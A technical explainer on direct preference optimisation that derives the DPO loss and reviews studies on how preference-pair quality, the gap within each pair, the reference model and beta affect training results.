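# Data risks in direct preference optimisation: preference pairs, coverage, response length, the reference model and beta

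## How DPO learns from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better response and away from the worse one, measured against a frozen reference model, which is usually a copy of the model made before DPO training began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO skips both stages. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about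 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at its best setting. The models in these tests had at most 6 billion parameters.

DPO trains a model by applying one formula to a set of preference pairs. Most of the possible problems with the data correspond to a term in that formula, so it helps to follow its derivation step by step.

### Responses as probabilities

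A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Seen this way, the model is a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of numbers below one, so it is tiny. Researchers therefore work with its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and is measured in nats. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.3, has a log-probability of about −241 nats. A gain of 5 nats makes a response about 148 times more likely. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic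 AI* (2026) stresses that DPO uses this sum over tokens, not the average.

DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good example responses and train the model to raise their log-probability. The SFT loss has no term for bad examples, so the model learns only by imitating good ones. DPO can use both because it trains on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ (for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "losing").

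In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, where another model may have written the responses. Rafailov and colleagues did this for dialogue, using 170,000 conversations whose final responses came from an unidentified large language model. They had no matching SFT model, so they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

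### The Bradley–Terry model of preference

A label records only which response the labeller preferred. To turn labels into something a model can maximise, DPO uses an assumption from statistics that every response has a hidden numerical score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance a labeller prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards.

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

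This is the Bradley–Terry model. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Zermelo documented the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Elo's chess ratings use a closely related model.

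The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt does not change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe two common ways that real preferences violate the model's assumptions. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no set of scores, one for each response, can reproduce that cycle. Annotators also differ in taste, and pairwise labels alone cannot identify groups with different preferences.

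### From the reward to the loss

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already used. Find the policy that earns a high reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ (beta) sets the penalty per nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate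 only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of the following quantity, written without its arguments $x$ and $y$ for brevity:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \frac{r}{\beta} \;=\; \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}}$$

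The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

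$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 0.5. The optimal policy then gives B a probability of 23% if beta is 0.5 and 94% if beta is 0.1.

For real text nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of exactly 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

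$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ subtracts out. What remains is a preference probability that contains only the policy, the reference model and beta. The last step puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fits it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

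$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Three names make it easier to discuss. The log-ratio of a response, $\rho_\theta(y)$ in the formula, is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta \times \text{margin})$. Beta times the log-ratio is the implicit reward, the score that DPO in effect assigns to a response. (Usage varies, and some papers fold beta into the margin.)

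Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the rewriting does not restrict which rewards the method can represent. Any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model differs from some implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and this difference changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and steps the opposite way. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule does the rest:

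$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term on the right directs the update towards raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. Every token of both responses contributes. Because both effects act on the same parameters, they can interfere, so a single step does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely.

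The sigmoid in front is a weight, the same for both pushes. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair starts with a margin of zero and hence a weight of one half, because the policy and the reference model are identical at the outset. With beta at 0.1, a pair whose margin has reached 10 has a weight of 0.27, and at a margin of 30 the weight is below 0.05. A pair that the policy has got backwards, with a margin of −10, has a weight of 0.73. Training thus concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly or only barely orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. (Anyone checking their derivation should use the main text. The appendix swaps the two responses, and the weight it prints grows where it should shrink.)

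The reference model does not appear in the bracket because its probabilities are constants, so their gradient is zero. During training it affects the updates only through the weight. The loss also has no separate KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, and they think this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

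### The same loss from two different outcomes

If beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred response in a pair has gained 5 nats relative to the reference model and the rejected response has lost 5, the margin is 5 − (−5) = 10. Beta times the margin is 1, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$. If the preferred response has instead lost 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 15, the margin is −5 − (−15) = 10, so the loss is the same.

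| State of the pair | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both fall | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

The loss and the weight are identical in the two outcomes, although the preferred response becomes 148 times more likely than before in one and 148 times less likely in the other. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it does not determine the probability of either response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the loss puts no direct constraint on how probability spreads over all the other responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the extreme case of a policy that assigns the preferred response a probability of only 0.1 and the rejected response zero. This policy minimises the loss on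 that pair, wherever the remaining 0.9 goes.

The margin measures change from the reference model, so a policy can have a good margin and still favour the rejected response. If the reference model put the rejected response 20 nats ahead, a margin of 10 nats leaves the rejected response 10 nats ahead. Liu and colleagues highlight this discrepancy as a consequence of the dependence on the reference model.

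In practice, DPO can lower the probability of both responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a small model, GPT-2 Medium, through 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats. Normal training repeats the data far less, so the size of these falls does not show how far log-probabilities would fall in a typical run.

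The gap in that run was still widening at the end, and the loss gives it little reason to stop. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, describe the optimum for any two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

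If labellers saw the same pair many times and split 73 to 27, the optimal margin at beta 0.1 would be about 10, and training would settle there. When each pair has only one label, 100% of the recorded preference goes to one response. No finite margin then minimises the loss, and further training keeps widening the margin by smaller and smaller steps.

The same formula explains why the derivation produced a single optimal policy, while the worked example shows that very different policies can have equal loss. Kim and colleagues observe that the full set of ratios between response probabilities determines the whole distribution, since probabilities must sum to one. A dataset with one pair per prompt supplies only one of these ratios for each prompt, and the others depend on how the network generalises.

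### The optimum in terms of the data

The solution with $e^{r/\beta}$ refers to a reward that nobody observes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, describe the policy that minimises the loss using only the data. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the density of preferred responses in the dataset, meaning how often a given response turns up as the preferred one, and let $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the density of rejected responses. Their Theorem 4.3 states:

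$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a power of how often it is preferred divided by how often it is rejected. The exponent is 1/beta, so with beta at 0.1, a response that appears twice as often among the preferred as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. With beta at 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the reference density cancels and the optimal policy reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. The formula is the earlier solution with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ in place of the reward. The result does not need the Bradley–Terry model to hold, which is an advantage because a developer with a finished dataset usually cannot check whether it does.

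The theorem needs two other assumptions. One is that the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, each from its own distribution. The theorem then follows from the ratio formula of Kim and colleagues. The chance of drawing A as the preferred response and B as the rejected one is $\pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and the chance of the reverse is $\pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. Dividing the first by the second leaves the two density ratios.

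Pairs made by sorting two candidates into better and worse break this assumption. For example, suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, which are always compared with each other, and A wins 73% of the time. At beta 0.1, the true minimiser of the loss has a margin of about 10. The theorem gives a margin of about 20, because A makes up 73% of the preferred responses and 27% of the rejected ones, and B the reverse. The error arises because B must lose whenever A wins, which makes the draws completely dependent. The theorem fits better when the two sides have separate sources, such as human writers for the preferred responses and a weaker model for the rejected ones. For sorted pairs, it predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

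The other condition is that the policy can take any distribution. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, and so does the solution by way of the reward. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest fit to the true reward among the rewards the network can express, and that the measure of closeness depends on the number of comparisons for each pair.

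Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter that raises the first response by exactly as much as it lowers the second. All three start out equally likely. Most of the data compares the first response with the third, and the first usually wins. The policy can fit those comparisons only by raising the first response, which lowers the second, the best of the three. Training therefore reduces the policy's average reward, even though every label is sound and the data is unlimited. One parameter is a severe restriction, and the analysis assumes a large beta, which keeps the policy near its starting point, but the example shows that the mix of comparisons can matter even when no individual comparison is wrong.

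The data and the settings each affect a specific part of these formulas. The choice of preference pairs determines $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and therefore what DPO rewards. Coverage, meaning how well the data represents the responses that the trained policy may produce, determines where the ratio between $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ is defined. For a response that never appears as chosen or rejected, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Length affects the log-ratio, which is a sum with one term for every token. The reference model multiplies the whole expression for the optimum, and during training it sets the zero point for every margin in the loss. Beta scales the margin inside the sigmoid and appears in the optimum as the exponent $1/\beta$, so a small beta magnifies any difference in the pairs, including those the model was not meant to learn.

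## Quality of the preferred response and the gap between the two

A preference pair can be useful because its preferred response is good, or because that response is much better than the rejected one. The cost of the data depends heavily on which of these DPO needs. Good responses usually come from skilled writers or large models, while anyone can run two small models and pair the better one's output with the worse one's.

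The formula for the optimum seems to favour relying on the gap between the two responses rather than the quality of the preferred one, since preferred responses enter it only through the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$. Experiments give a less clear answer. Two studies from 2025 appear to conflict, although both trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Allen Institute for AI's supervised fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preferred responses dominates and that the rejected ones matter much less. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, concluded that the difference within each pair can be enough to improve the model, even when both responses are worse than what it already writes.

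### Better preferred responses at the same gap

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to every prompt and used a reward model, a network that scores responses, to sort them into five tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained on different pairs, either keeping the best response as the preferred one and varying the rejected one, or keeping the worst as the rejected one and varying the preferred one.

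Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent. The length-controlled version, used throughout this section, corrects for the judge's liking for long answers. The untrained model won 12.7% of the comparisons. These are the results for prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, along with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

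| Preferred | Rejected | Mean reward, preferred | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 79.3 |

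Changing the preferred tier moves the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected tier moves it by 2.9. These figures don't fully separate quality from the gap, because a better preferred response also widens the gap when the rejected one stays the same. Two rows with almost equal gaps give a fairer comparison. Best over low has a gap of 3.97 and scores 34.5, while low over worst has a gap of 3.64 and scores 25.8. Most of the difference in score must come from the quality of the responses.

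Pan and colleagues say that performance follows no steady trend as the rejected response changes, but this is true only of their smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts). On UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts), the AlpacaEval score rises a little each time the rejected response gets worse, so a wider gap seems to help there.

In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the two factors more carefully by building four datasets from UltraFeedback, with large or small gaps and high- or low-quality preferred responses. Between datasets with similar gaps, better preferred responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gaps were large and 7.1 when they were small. They then made two more datasets by keeping the preferred responses and replacing the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Per unit of reward,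 improving the preferred responses added between 2 and 4 points, and widening the gap added less than 1.

The effect is much smaller on other benchmarks. In the same comparisons, better preferred responses added 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K and 3.0 and 1.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people or other judges like, and AlpacaEval measures something very similar, so "quality" in this experiment is inherently related to the benchmark where it has the largest effect.

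Pan and colleagues use the density ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to explain why the rejected responses matter so little. Suppose two datasets have the same preferred responses, and their rejected responses differ only in regions where preferred responses are rare. The ratio is then low in those regions for both datasets and the same elsewhere, so the two optimal policies are similar. By this argument, replacing bad rejected responses with even worse ones changes little, but a rejected response that resembles the preferred ones can still matter a lot.

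### When DPO reduces to imitation

Pan and colleagues proved a stronger result for the case where the preferred responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers, and the model being trained writes a new rejected response for every update. In this case, DPO does nearly the same thing as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

The proof starts from the weight in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$. When beta times the margin is small, this is about $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4}\beta \times \text{margin}$. Take the constant $\tfrac{1}{2}$ first. It multiplies the push up on the preferred response and the push down on the rejected one. But the rejected response is a sample from the policy itself, and for such samples the average gradient is zero:

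$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The pushes on the rejected responses cancel, and only the pull towards the preferred responses is left. The second part of the weight adds a small correction, which includes the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. Together they give

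$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss. The approximation is good early in training and gets worse as margins grow. At a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 10, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximate weight is 0.25. At a margin of 30, the approximate weight is negative, although the true weight is always positive.

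In practice, the two methods performed similarly. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and further SFT on the same preferred responses scored 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Most of the gain in this setting therefore does not require rejected responses.

The result depends on the rejected responses being fresh. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tülu model on a similar-looking dataset, with strong responses from other models as preferred and the model's own weak responses, sampled once before training, as rejected. The model averaged 15.9 over three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 when either response in a pair could be its own. The cancellation fails in such data because the rejected responses are a low-scoring selection rather than a random sample from the policy, and because they go out of date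 as soon as the policy changes. He and colleagues suggest a further cause, that the model learns to tell its own style from other models' styles.

### Weak responses paired with weaker ones

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama 3 models on the remaining data. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from imitating worse responses. Surprisingly, DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

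Their delta learning hypothesis generalises from this. It holds that there are natural preference pairs whose preferred response is no better than what the model can already do, so that imitating it does not help, and which nevertheless improve the model when it trains on the comparison. A cleaner test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers as the preferred responses and those of its 3B sibling as the rejected ones. No preferred response could then be beyond the model's ability. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed gave 63.2. The gain is small, but it disappears when the direction of the comparison changes. (In a toy version with bold headings, the model overshot its preferred examples by a huge amount.)

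For the large-scale test, Geng and colleagues replaced the responses in the Tülu 3 preference data. The Allen Institute had built the original dataset by collecting responses from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paying around $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every rejected one, without checking which was better. When they later used GPT-4o to compare the pairs, its choices matched the size-based labels 80.5% of the time.

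| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average, 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original data is too small to mean much, especially as Geng and colleagues picked the best of several settings and random seeds. Still, matching the original data at all is striking. Data generation also took only about 6% of the computation.

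The 3B model's average score of 57.5 is almost the same as Tülu's 57.2, but the two differ widely on individual benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3B model scores 63.1 and Tülu scores 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 is unsurprising, because the preferred responses came from a much better model. Other benchmarks give better evidence for the hypothesis. The 3B model follows instructions less well than Tülu (64.0 against 71.3 on the benchmark IFEval), yet training on its responses raised Tülu's score to 78.6. The Llama pairs raised Tülu's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the Llama model that wrote the preferred responses scores only 75.7.

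When preference pairs come from two models chosen for their overall strength, the pairs also reflect traits on which the stronger model is worse. For example, Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests) than Qwen 1.5B. After training on the pairs, Tülu's average on three tests of jailbreak resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause.

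### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on responses from each of the 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, which come in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100,000 prompts and used GPT-4o to rate the responses from each size on a five-point scale. Performance rose with the average rating gap between the paired models up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

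The quality of the preferred response had a more limited effect. Pairs with preferred responses from the 1.5B model, which is far weaker than Tülu, helped less than the gap between the two responses predicted. Once the preferred responses came from a model about as good as Tülu, better ones added little. Geng and colleagues compared the best result for each preferred model, which favours larger models because they can be paired with more smaller ones and so have more chances to do well. The finding is more convincing because the gains levelled off despite this advantage. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model better than Tülu, and it kept improving as that model got larger. Even so, SFT on responses from the 72B model gained less than DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model.

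Two of the 21 datasets, which paired the 72B model with the 32B or the 14B model, left Tülu worse than before training, and the probability of both responses fell during the run. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are far better than anything the model being trained writes, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. They leave open what a gap needs besides size to be useful.

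### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works in a simple classification problem. The inputs are random points $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane each point lies. A unit vector $\theta^*$ defines this plane. Each model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and $\theta^*$. A student with 80% accuracy is 36 degrees off, and one with 50% accuracy is 90 degrees off.

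Two teachers label each point, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label $y_c$ to the worse teacher's label $y_r$. The loss is $-[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)]$, a stripped-down relative of DPO with no sigmoid and no reference model. Each update moves the student by a multiple of $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so points on which the teachers agree have no effect. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

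$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

One part of $v$ lies along $\theta^*$. Its size is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth. It is positive whenever the preferred teacher is better, however bad both of them are. The other part, $v_\perp$, comes from the teachers' mistakes. It can harm the student if it lines up with the student's own mistakes, $s_\perp$, which are the part of the student's normalised vector perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Training helps at first if the useful part is larger:

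$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle s_\perp, v_\perp \rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the term on the right is usually close to zero. In Geng and colleagues' example, the student has 80% accuracy and the teachers have 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

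They do not say by how much, but we can calculate it from their formulas. If the errors of all three models are perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. It then declines because the student is turning towards $v$, which is only about 57% accurate. The theorem therefore holds only if training stops in time.

However, mistakes that both teachers make cancel in the subtraction. If both err in exactly the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's errors, the student can reach about 87%. Two models from one family, with similar training data, probably share many errors. This may partly explain why pairs such as Qwen 3B over 1.5B work so well, though Geng and colleagues did not test pairs from different families.

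### Whether the two studies really conflict

Different benchmarks do not fully explain the two studies' differing results. Pan and colleagues found their large effect on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks in the other study's average, but the 3B-over-1.5B pairs also did well on AlpacaEval 2. They brought Tülu to 36.1, compared with 36.5 for Pan and colleagues' best dataset. The two teams generated answers with different settings, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but weak preferred responses did not prevent a high score.

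A more promising explanation is that the gaps in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback datasets were all already so large that widening them added little. The smallest average gap was 1.34 units of reward. If the reward model's scores behave like Bradley–Terry rewards, the better response in a pair with that gap would win about 79% of the time. That is close to the 80.5% agreement between GPT-4o and the labels for Qwen 3B over 1.5B, and the gap in those pairs was already past the point where gains level off. The conversion is rough, since the two judges differ and the gaps within each dataset vary widely around the average. But if it is approximately right, the gap had little effect in one study for the same reason that gains levelled off in the other.

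Pan and colleagues found that quality had a large effect, while Geng and colleagues found that the effect faded once the preferred responses were as good as the model's own. The range of response quality may explain the difference. Many of the responses in UltraFeedback came from models of 2023 and earlier, such as Alpaca-7B and Falcon-40B. Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may well be worse than what Tülu writes, and in that range Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters. Readers cannot check this from the published numbers, because Pan and colleagues do not report how their reward model scores Tülu's own answers. The step from the high to the best tier is evidence against this explanation, since it added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, the largest gain of any step, with no sign of a plateau.

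The studies also differ on whether the preferred responses limit how good the model can become. Pan and colleagues argue that one cannot reasonably expect a model to become much better than its preferred examples. Their formula supports this when beta is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, but in general it allows the model to surpass those examples.

The DPO optimum can be better than the reference model even when both the preferred and rejected responses are worse than it. Suppose a good feature appears in 70% of the reference model's responses, 60% of the preferred responses and 40% of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred responses would pull the model down towards 60%. For DPO, the odds of the feature under the reference model are 70 to 30, or 2.33. At a beta of 1, the density ratio between preferred and rejected responses multiplies these odds by $(0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6)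 = 2.25$, which gives 5.25, or a probability of 84%. At a beta of 0.5, the factor is $2.25^2$ and the probability is 92%.

When the policy writes fresh rejected responses, they improve along with it, so the gap between preferred and rejected responses shrinks as the policy approaches the preferred ones, and training settles near them. When a fixed weaker model writes the rejected responses, the gap never shrinks, and the loss keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. That direction may not remain a good one, as the drop in jailbreak resistance illustrates.

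The training settings may add to the effect. Pan and colleagues used the standard loss with a beta of 0.1. Geng and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the length of the response and tried betas of 5 and 10. For two 700-token responses and a margin of 10 nats, the weight on the pair is 0.27 under the first setting and 0.48 under the second with a beta of 5. Such pairs therefore keep more of their influence on training under the second setting. Neither study compared the two settings, so how much they contribute to the disagreement is unknown.

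The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work, adopted the recipe for Olmo 3, its family of open models released in November 2025. For the reasoning versions, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, a far larger difference in size than between the 3B and 1.5B models. Qwen3-32B is also much larger than the smaller Olmo model, which has 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 therefore shows a developer relying on a large, easily produced gap, but it does not test the bolder claim that weak preferred responses are enough.

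### Choosing the rejected response

Developers often have the model write several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined as they went from 5 samples per prompt to 200, even though more samples improve the best response and widen the gap.

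To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations (SD) on either side. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairs. These are the AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Rejected | Preferred: −2 SD | −1 SD | Mean | +1 SD | +2 SD | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
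| Lowest | 25.4 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| −2 SD | | 29.6 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| −1 SD | | | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| Mean | | | | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| +1 SD | | | | | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| +2 SD | | | | | | 25.9 |

These results give some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. Raising the quality of both responses together while keeping the gap at two standard deviations (SD) increases the score from 38.8 to 43.7 to 47.8, so quality matters even at a fixed gap. With the preferred response kept at +2 SD, the score is almost the same whether the rejected response is at −2 SD, −1 SD or the mean, but it drops to 34.6 when the rejected response is at +1 SD. The gap therefore has to reach a certain size, but widening it further doesn't help.

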